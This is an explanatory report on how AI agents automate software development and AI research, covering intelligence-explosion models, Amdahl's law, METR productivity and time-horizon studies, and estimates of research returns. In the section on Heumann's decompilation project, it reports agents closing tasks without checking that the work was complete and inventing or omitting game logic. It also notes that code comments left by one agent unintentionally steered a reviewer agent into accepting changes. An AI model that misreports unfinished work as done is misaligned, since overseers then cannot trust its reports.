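# Societal consequences of AI systems that automate software development and AI research

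## Automated software work, automated AI research and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Automated software development is the use of AI systems to write, test and release computer programs with little human work. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the AI research and engineering that people would otherwise do. The two overlap because AI systems are software, and the people who build them spend much of their time programming. A system that programs well can therefore help to build its successor. Since the 1960s, some writers have expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI.

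AI agents now do such work. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. If a shop's payment page fails, a chatbot can suggest causes, while an agent can open the code, reproduce the fault, change a few lines, run the tests and submit the correction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, says that agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test ideas, though people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

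### Software work and AI research

Work on a software product falls into roughly six stages. Take a bank that wants its customers to be able to cancel a transfer.

- Specification settles what the program must do, for instance that a customer has ten minutes to cancel.
- Coding turns that decision into instructions for a computer.
- Testing runs the program on many cases, including awkward ones such as a cancellation in the last second.
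- In review, a second programmer reads the change and looks for errors and security holes that the tests would miss.
- Release puts the new version on the bank's servers and its customers' phones.
- Maintenance is everything afterwards: repairing faults, updating components that other people wrote, adapting to new rules. It can go on for years.

Coding is only one of the six. If a tool makes it nearly free, the bank still has to make the same decision about the ten minutes, and it has more code to review.

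AI research proceeds in a cycle. A researcher has an idea, for example that a model would learn arithmetic from fewer examples if the training data came in a different order, and tests it on a small model. If the idea works, researchers use it in a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a full-sized model over weeks or months. They then measure what the finished model can do and where it fails, which gives them new ideas.

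Most of the labour in this cycle is software work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the labour between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write the code for an experiment, watch for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. A programmer at the bank would find the engineers' tasks familiar, but not the scientists' tasks or the training run, whose result nobody can work out beforehand by reading the code.

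The same report ranks the tasks from easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, generating ideas, and strategy and leadership. Standard tests of AI ability existed for the first two, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for the last two. Outsiders may therefore see little sign of progress on the hardest tasks until shortly before AI can do the whole job.

### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and elasticity

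Compute means computing power, and AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute builds a model in a run that lasts months. Experimental compute tests research ideas, for example by training twenty small models to compare twenty mixtures of data. Inference compute runs a finished model, whether it is answering a customer or working as a coding agent. Experiments can take far more compute than the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used 90%. An automated researcher needs inference compute instead of a salary, but it needs experimental compute just as a human researcher does.

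Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing is needed to reach a given level of AI capability. It doubles when the same result takes half the computing. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the computing needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. That requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

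Better algorithms have the same effect as extra chips but don't require new factories. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". All three factors are uncertain, so their product is even more uncertain.

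The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. For an output Y and an input X, the elasticity is ∂log Y / ∂log X, so if Y = X^a, the elasticity is a. For example, if one percent more researchers make half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. With this form, twice as many researchers would make 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as many discoveries.

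Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.3%, then the efficiency gain raises research output by 0.6%. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is over the size of a few such elasticities.

### Four different claims

"Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems, but writers mean different things by it. AISI keeps the term for full automation with no human intervention. Others, as Cunningham and colleagues note, stretch it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would take in most technologies in history. At least four claims travel under the name:

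- AI helps with AI research.
- AI could do all of AI research, as well as human researchers and at no greater cost.
- AI progress would then keep getting faster even if the numbers of researchers and chips stayed fixed. This is self-sustaining acceleration.
- AI capability would reach infinity in a finite time. This is what "intelligence explosion" means in formal models.

AI already helps with AI research and engineering. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, cites Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and engineering work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

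AI may not take over the remaining tasks as readily as the first ones, which may be unusually easy to describe and check. Tasks that AI can't do would limit how much the whole project can speed up, a principle known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and agents make it instantaneous. The project then takes 60% as long, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and further improvements in coding can't shorten it. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new contribution only people can make. Other workshop participants expected faster research to let AI take over each difficult task in turn. Even if AI could do all the work, companies might keep employing people for a while because new methods spread slowly or regulators require it.

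Full automation would make progress accelerate only if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If every further doubling requires three times as much research as the last, the next three take 18, 27 and about 40 months, so progress slows down even though no human is involved. If every further doubling requires only one and a half times as much, the next three take 9, just under 7 and about 5 months, so progress accelerates.

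Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold for an intelligence explosion as an elasticity. With people and chips fixed, a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency must raise the rate of new improvements by more than one percent. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the corresponding figure is well below one, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. AI may differ because improvements to it also make it a more capable researcher. A large enough partial contribution from AI could meet the threshold, while full automation might not. The researchers' rough calibration puts current feedback below the threshold but rising.

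Accelerating progress need not make capability infinite in a finite time. In the faster of the two examples, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, and the times add up to 48 months, so an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. But if the doublings took 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the doubling), the total time would grow without limit. Each doubling would still be quicker than the last, but capability would be finite at every date.

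The elasticities can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until another part accounts for nearly all the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

Outside formal models, people use "intelligence explosion" more loosely. GovAI uses it to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less. This definition doesn't require infinite growth or lasting acceleration. Three years of progress in four months, followed by a long stall, would qualify, and governments and employers would still have had only four months to adjust. This looser event is the one that matters for society, and showing that infinite growth is impossible does not rule it out.

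### How the idea developed, 1965 to 2023

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) supplied the basic argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The new idea was that intelligence could be used to improve its own design. The argument does not account for how much harder each machine is to design than the last, so it goes directly from full automation to an explosion.

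In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985), a physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, modeled how fast an intelligence explosion could proceed. He treated machines as additions to the community of computer scientists. Spending money on machines enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more machines. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Once the machines matched the human community in size, that cost would halve every two years. If the yearly budget could buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the community's capacity would become infinite in his equations after about 11 years.

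Solomonoff did not take this literally. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and he forecast growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years. To illustrate the effect on society, he listed a century of novelties, including cars, aeroplanes, fission power and lasers, and asked the reader to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement, meaning growth whose rate rises with the quantity that is growing. They add that in finite systems, friction normally bends such a curve into an S shape long before the infinite point.

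*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a 2008 exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over where such growth would take place. Yudkowsky, who had popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", thought that a single system improving itself could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson expected the gains to be spread across many firms that learn from and trade with one another, so in his view a fast transition could still leave power widely dispersed.

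Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought the question into economic growth theory in 2017. Cunningham and colleagues summarise that work as deriving the conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate, or even explode. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy built an early formal model of an AI take-off around compute, which researchers can count and forecast.

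### From cheaper software to public institutions

Several consequences for society depend on only the weakest of the four claims, or on none of them. Agents that write and release programs make software cheaper whether or not AI research speeds up. Cheaper software puts pressure on the companies that sell it and changes what programmers are paid to do. It also leads to more changes in the systems people depend on, and faults and security holes get through if nobody has time to check those changes.

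The same agents speed up research inside AI companies, as far as compute, data and human judgement allow. It is uncertain whether this speedup will extend to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against an automatic test, from the broad ones that most economic output depends on, and the narrow ones could advance quickly while the broad ones do not. An AI company has plenty of data about its own research but very little about running a hospital ward or a building site, so it might automate its research completely and still need years to make its systems useful in either place.

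An intelligence explosion could shift power before it shifts economic output. A lead of a few months over a competitor is a modest advantage when progress is slow, but GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could make it decisive, between companies or between states. Courts, regulators and legislatures would also have less time to notice changes and respond.

Society also affects the pace of AI research. Revenue from useful AI pays for more chips, which are used for further research. Public opposition can slow this by blocking the data centres that house the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local resistance in the first three months of 2026.

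## How AI agents write, test and release software

Suppose the bank that wants cancellable transfers gives the job to AI agents. A product manager tells them that customers should be able to cancel a transfer within ten minutes of sending it. One agent makes a plan, others write the code and the tests, and another reviews their work. Release software then installs the new version and monitors it for faults. No one at the bank writes any of the code, but people still have work to do at every step, and each step can go wrong in different ways.

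*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a real pipeline of this kind. (Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write.) Over three months, the programmer Heumann and several other enthusiasts had agents reconstruct the source code of a commercial shooter game. They started with three agents to do the work and one to review it.

### One change from goal to release

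The person who sets the goal nearly always leaves something out, such as whether the ten minutes start when the customer presses the button or when the bank accepts the transfer, or what happens if the recipient has already spent the money. An agent may choose an answer itself and carry on. In Heumann's project, the goals also conflicted. The group wanted an accurate copy of the game, but also bug fixes and versions for other operating systems, so it was often unclear whether a difference from the original was a fault or an improvement. The group later postponed everything except accuracy.

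An agent then splits the goal into tasks small enough to finish one at a time. A person who catches a misunderstanding at this stage saves the most work, because no code exists yet. Heumann's agents kept an entry in an issue tracker for each source file, with labels for priority. Agents don't always follow the plan. Heumann's agents sometimes moved to a new function before finishing the last one, or closed an entry without checking that the work was complete.

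To write code, an agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and uses the result to choose the next edit. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its "context", and Heumann found that agents lost focus as it filled up. By default, the software condensed this text when the context was 90% full. The group lowered the threshold to 42%. Every agent also received an automatic hourly instruction to reread a document of goals and rules, which people spent a lot of time refining. The agents still made up game logic, or left it out where it seemed unnecessary. They also replaced direct reads of the game's settings with a lookup that was orders of magnitude slower.

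Every change then goes through automated tests. When a test failed in Heumann's project, a message appeared in a chat channel that all the agents and people could read. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a person who knows the business has to say which cases matter. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, an agent that starts the bank's ten minutes at the wrong moment may write a test with the same mistake, and the test will pass.

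A second agent can review the change, and in Heumann's project the reviewer caught bugs. But it did not question design decisions, and it tended to accept departures from the original game if the agent that wrote the code had left a comment justifying them. These comments unintentionally acted as instructions to the reviewer. A bank would want a person to read at least the changes to code that moves money, but agents can produce changes faster than anyone can read them.

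The steps of a release are fairly easy to automate. Software can give the new version to 1% of customers, compare their error rate with everyone else's, and restore the old version if errors rise. This catches crashes and slow pages, but not a cancel button that runs without errors and returns the money to the wrong account. The bank is responsible for such mistakes, so it needs a person to approve the release and someone on call afterwards. Each fault found becomes a new goal, and the cycle starts again.

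### Why automatic checking decides what agents can finish

Decompiling a program means recreating its source code, the text that programmers write, from the machine code that a computer runs. After a month, Heumann's agents had decompiled about 80% of the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. The rebuilt game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was easy to read. Much of the code behaved differently from the original, although the group had taken these results as a sign of quality. The project needed an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original and returned a pass or a fail. By October, 83% of the game's functions matched the original byte for byte, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

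A check of this kind can make an unreliable agent fairly reliable. Suppose an agent gets a function right in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 89% for ten attempts and 99% for twenty. The agent can keep trying until a version passes the check, which requires only more computing. Without a check, somebody has to find the correct version among twenty that all look plausible.

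A check on an AI agent's work has to be accurate, especially on hard tasks, where fewer attempts are correct. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones. If 20% of all attempts are correct, about 4% of those that pass are wrong, but if only 1% are correct, that share rises to about half.

Companies also use automatic checks to train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Models therefore get the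 most practice at the same kind of work that agents can retry with little effort.

In autumn 2026, agents rebuilt the source code of video games, which showed how much they can do when there is a good way to check their work. Studios usually sell games only as machine code, so hobbyists recreate the source code to find glitches, make modified versions, preserve old games or run them on new machines. Most projects for console games aim for a "matching" decompilation, in which the studio's original compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) produces exactly the same bytes from the new source code as are in the original game.

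FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) describes the procedure. Contributors first identify the original compiler and its settings, because the bytes never match with any others. They split the game into files of low-level code that still build into an exact copy, then replace that code with readable C, one function at a time. A tool produces a rough draft of each function, which almost never matches at first. The contributor adjusts the draft and compares again until it matches exactly, so nobody has to argue about whether a guess is close enough.

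TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* likens the original program to an answer key, which lets an agent work for hours without supervision. Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, according to the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a website for such projects. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported that the administrator announced on 15 October that the site was closing. The administrator said that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made it impossible to tell which projects people were leading, and that the progress counters that once motivated volunteers had become "a hollow numbers game". The closure was partial. The site turned off its public index and stopped taking new entries but kept tracking existing projects, according to Kicevski (2026) in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index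 as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*.

TechSpot notes that many of the agents' successes that autumn built on five or six years of volunteers' work, and that the tools for comparing and converting code had also matured. Checking a copy against the original program tests only whether the two match, so a copy that passes reproduces the original's bugs and security holes. A version for a new machine has no original to match, and the administrator of decomp.dev complained that people were racing to release barely functional versions of this kind.

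Some business software can be checked against known answers. A bank that replaces an old program for overnight payments can run the two side by side and compare their outputs. The ten-minute cancellation is new, so the bank has nothing to compare it with, and somebody there has to say what counts as correct.

### How much faster the whole job becomes

Amdahl's law also gives the overall speed-up when several stages improve at once. If each stage i takes a share fᵢ of the original time and becomes sᵢ times faster, the speed-up of the whole job is

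S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃ + …)

Suppose a change takes ten working days: four for coding, three for testing and review, and three for everything else, such as deciding what to build and waiting for approval.

| Working days | Before | Coding 10 times faster | Testing and review also 5 times faster | Coding 10 times faster, testing and review twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
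| Testing and review | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Everything else | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 1.56 | 2.5 | 1.06 |

A tenfold gain in coding speed makes the whole job only 1.56 times faster. Speeding up testing and review as well raises the figure to 2.5, and even if coding, testing and review took no time, the other three days of work would limit it to 3.3. If agents write code that takes people twice as long to check, nearly all the gain disappears, as the last column shows.

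The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that the amount of work stays the same. But a developer with several agents may finish more changes in a week even though each takes nearly as long as before. Counts of code don't measure how much more useful work gets done. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research.

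### Measurements of developers at work

In one randomised trial in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covered 246 tasks in mature projects on which the developers had worked for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

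That slowdown is out of date, since the tools are several generations old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to save time, though the confidence intervals for both groups include zero effect. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

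METR (2026) judged the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Task times also became difficult to measure, because developers would start an agent on one task and work on another while they waited.

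METR thinks its estimates are too low because the missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this some support. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large time saving. The data still can't show how large the missing gains were. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against reading the trial as proof of an 18% productivity gain, as some posts had done.

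METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which all participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which fine-tunes a model, run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, METR did not need to find people willing to work without it, but the pilot could measure only the gain from one model to another, not the gain over working by hand. The task also had a clear automatic score, the program's running time, which much software work lacks.

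Surveys give higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much AI multiplied the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording of the question. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

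AI can speed up work much more than it raises the work's value, because it changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might spend a 40-hour week on analysis without AI. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher uses the other ten to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The researcher has then done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, which is three times the speed. But if the dashboard is worth no more than four hours of analysis, nobody would have spent 80 hours building it without AI, and the value of the week's work has risen by at most 10%.

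Answers about value can also be too high, because respondents have to imagine a month of work without AI and have nothing to check their guess against. In the 2025 trial, participants' estimates exceeded the measured effect by about 40 percentage points. Seven survey respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and half of the respondents regularly used the coding agent Claude Code. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people, so the size of the error today is unknown.

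Records of finished work do not depend on people's memory. The research group Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would take one experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work. The result shows that some engineers now produce far more code in a day than they could by hand, but it does not measure the code's value, and people who build a coding agent are not typical developers.

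Having a change merged into a project is a stricter standard than passing tests. SWE-bench is a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed its tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

### How long a task agents can finish

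METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with an eight-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take skilled people eight hours, though it may finish the others in far less time.

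The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. This is faster than even close observers expected. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

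The trend in time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The measurements are weakest for long tasks. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took people eight hours or more, and the human times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured (METR, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

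*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizons are much shorter in everyday work and at a higher success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than benchmark tasks.

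METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

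## How AI research could speed itself up

AI agents can speed up the research that produces better agents even if they do only part of a researcher's job. The speed-up may build on itself, or it may fade because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Economists compare these two effects using an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology.

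### Research by people

Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's equation to AI. With a constant added to set the units, it reads:

dA/dt = a × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, all of it human for now, and a is the constant. The two exponents describe how research works:

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
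- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, a × L^λ × A^(−β). Suppose λ and β are both 1, and 100 researchers raise efficiency by 10% a month. Once efficiency has doubled, the same 100 people raise it by only 5% a month, and the company needs 200 to get back to 10%. As long as β is above zero, a team of constant size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains.

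### Research by AI

In the earlier example, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research it can do. L therefore rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement adds research labour, which speeds up growth, but the remaining problems are harder, which slows it down. If λ is larger than β, the first effect is stronger and growth gets faster as efficiency rises. Researchers usually write this condition for self-sustaining acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

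The "return to research", r, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. In the earlier example, r is about 0.63 if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes one and a half times as much.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^(β(1−r)). The table shows the results if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4 months.

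| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | equally long | 1.15 times as long |
| Fifth doubling | 2.3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| All ten doublings | 23 months | 40 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. They take about two years if r is 1.2 and nearly seven if it is 0.8, though the two values are hard to tell apart in the data. The gap is narrower when β is smaller. If β is 0.25, ten doublings take about 2.8 years when r is 1.2 and 3.9 years when it is 0.8.

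The example sets no upper limit on efficiency, so with r at 1.2 and β at 1, efficiency would double infinitely many times within 31 months. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and the time needed to train each new model. It assumes that AI takes over all the research at once, whereas companies are handing it over gradually.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for partial automation. In their version, a 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of improvement directly by 1 − β percent, and it also acts through AI, which becomes more capable and adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than 1%. Rearranged, the condition is:

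r × (% rise in research effort per 1% rise in AI capability) × (% rise in capability per 1% rise in efficiency) > 1

In the example above, a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1% to research effort, so the last two numbers multiply to 1 and the condition is again r > 1. If people still do some of the work, better AI usually raises research effort by less, so r has to be higher to meet the condition. Sales of better AI can also pay for more chips, which adds further feedback loops.

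In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derived a similar threshold. His "recursive reproduction number" works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 it dies away. The pace of progress alone doesn't show whether the number is above 1, because a company can also progress quickly by spending more, and the growth may be hard to see at first.

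Burtsev also shows that the delay between generations limits the pace. If the number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next generation, its effect takes at least ten months to double, however productive the researchers are. In his model, the industry can also be above the threshold when no single company is, because companies learn from each other's improvements.

### Estimates of r

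The estimates of r come from research done by humans. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such ratios in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean an intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, without more chips.

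Their best-supported estimate of r is about 1.4, for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 to 3.5. They also made a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while research effort, approximated by the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

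Eth and Davidson think that most of these figures are too low for modern AI. The figures measure how much less computing power is needed to get the same result, so they leave out gains that let AI do something new. They also leave out techniques that add to the gains from better training, such as methods that make a finished model run faster. Correcting each omission might double the estimate of r. Their best guess is therefore that r is between 1 and 4, which would not be unusual for computing. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware, though that figure may be too high.

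But researchers were getting more compute while this software progress took place, and some of the progress may have depended on the added compute. For a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2. Research would slow down quickly at the bottom of this range and speed up quickly at the top. They consider an explosion "at least decently likely" once AI can do all the research. Even if r is below 1, they expect that AI could keep improving at about its current pace for a year or so without new chips.

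Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found ranges on both sides of 1 for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning. They consider the data on research effort and results very imperfect. For example, a count of researchers leaves out differences in skill and the compute each person had.

### How many years of progress could fit into one

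Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what might happen after AI takes over all the research at a company. They replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour, and kept the amount of compute the same.

Their equation treats research effort as a combination of labour (L) and experimental compute (C), L^α × C^(1−α), where α is the weight of labour. With compute fixed, extra labour counts for less, and r becomes αλ/β. Their middle values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2.

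With these values, 900 times the labour makes progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^(0.5×0.6), or about 2.8, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Having them think 30 times as fast adds no duplication, so it multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8 times, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. They assume software has recently doubled in usefulness every three months, so at 8 times the pace, the first doubling after full automation would take about 11 days.

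They arrived at their middle value for r by adjusting the figure for image recognition five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | judgement | 3 |
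| Researchers can't move on to larger computers, where easy gains remain | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find before full automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, but with a factor of 1.7, r would be about 1.0.

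The simulation therefore draws r at random from a wide range, 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of this range, on the logarithmic scale they use, lies above 1. It draws the initial speed-up from between 2 and 32. Many runs with different draws gave these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

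"Progress" here means all recent AI progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that half of it came from extra compute. The simulation adds no compute, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took three years, and getting from there to o3 took another three.

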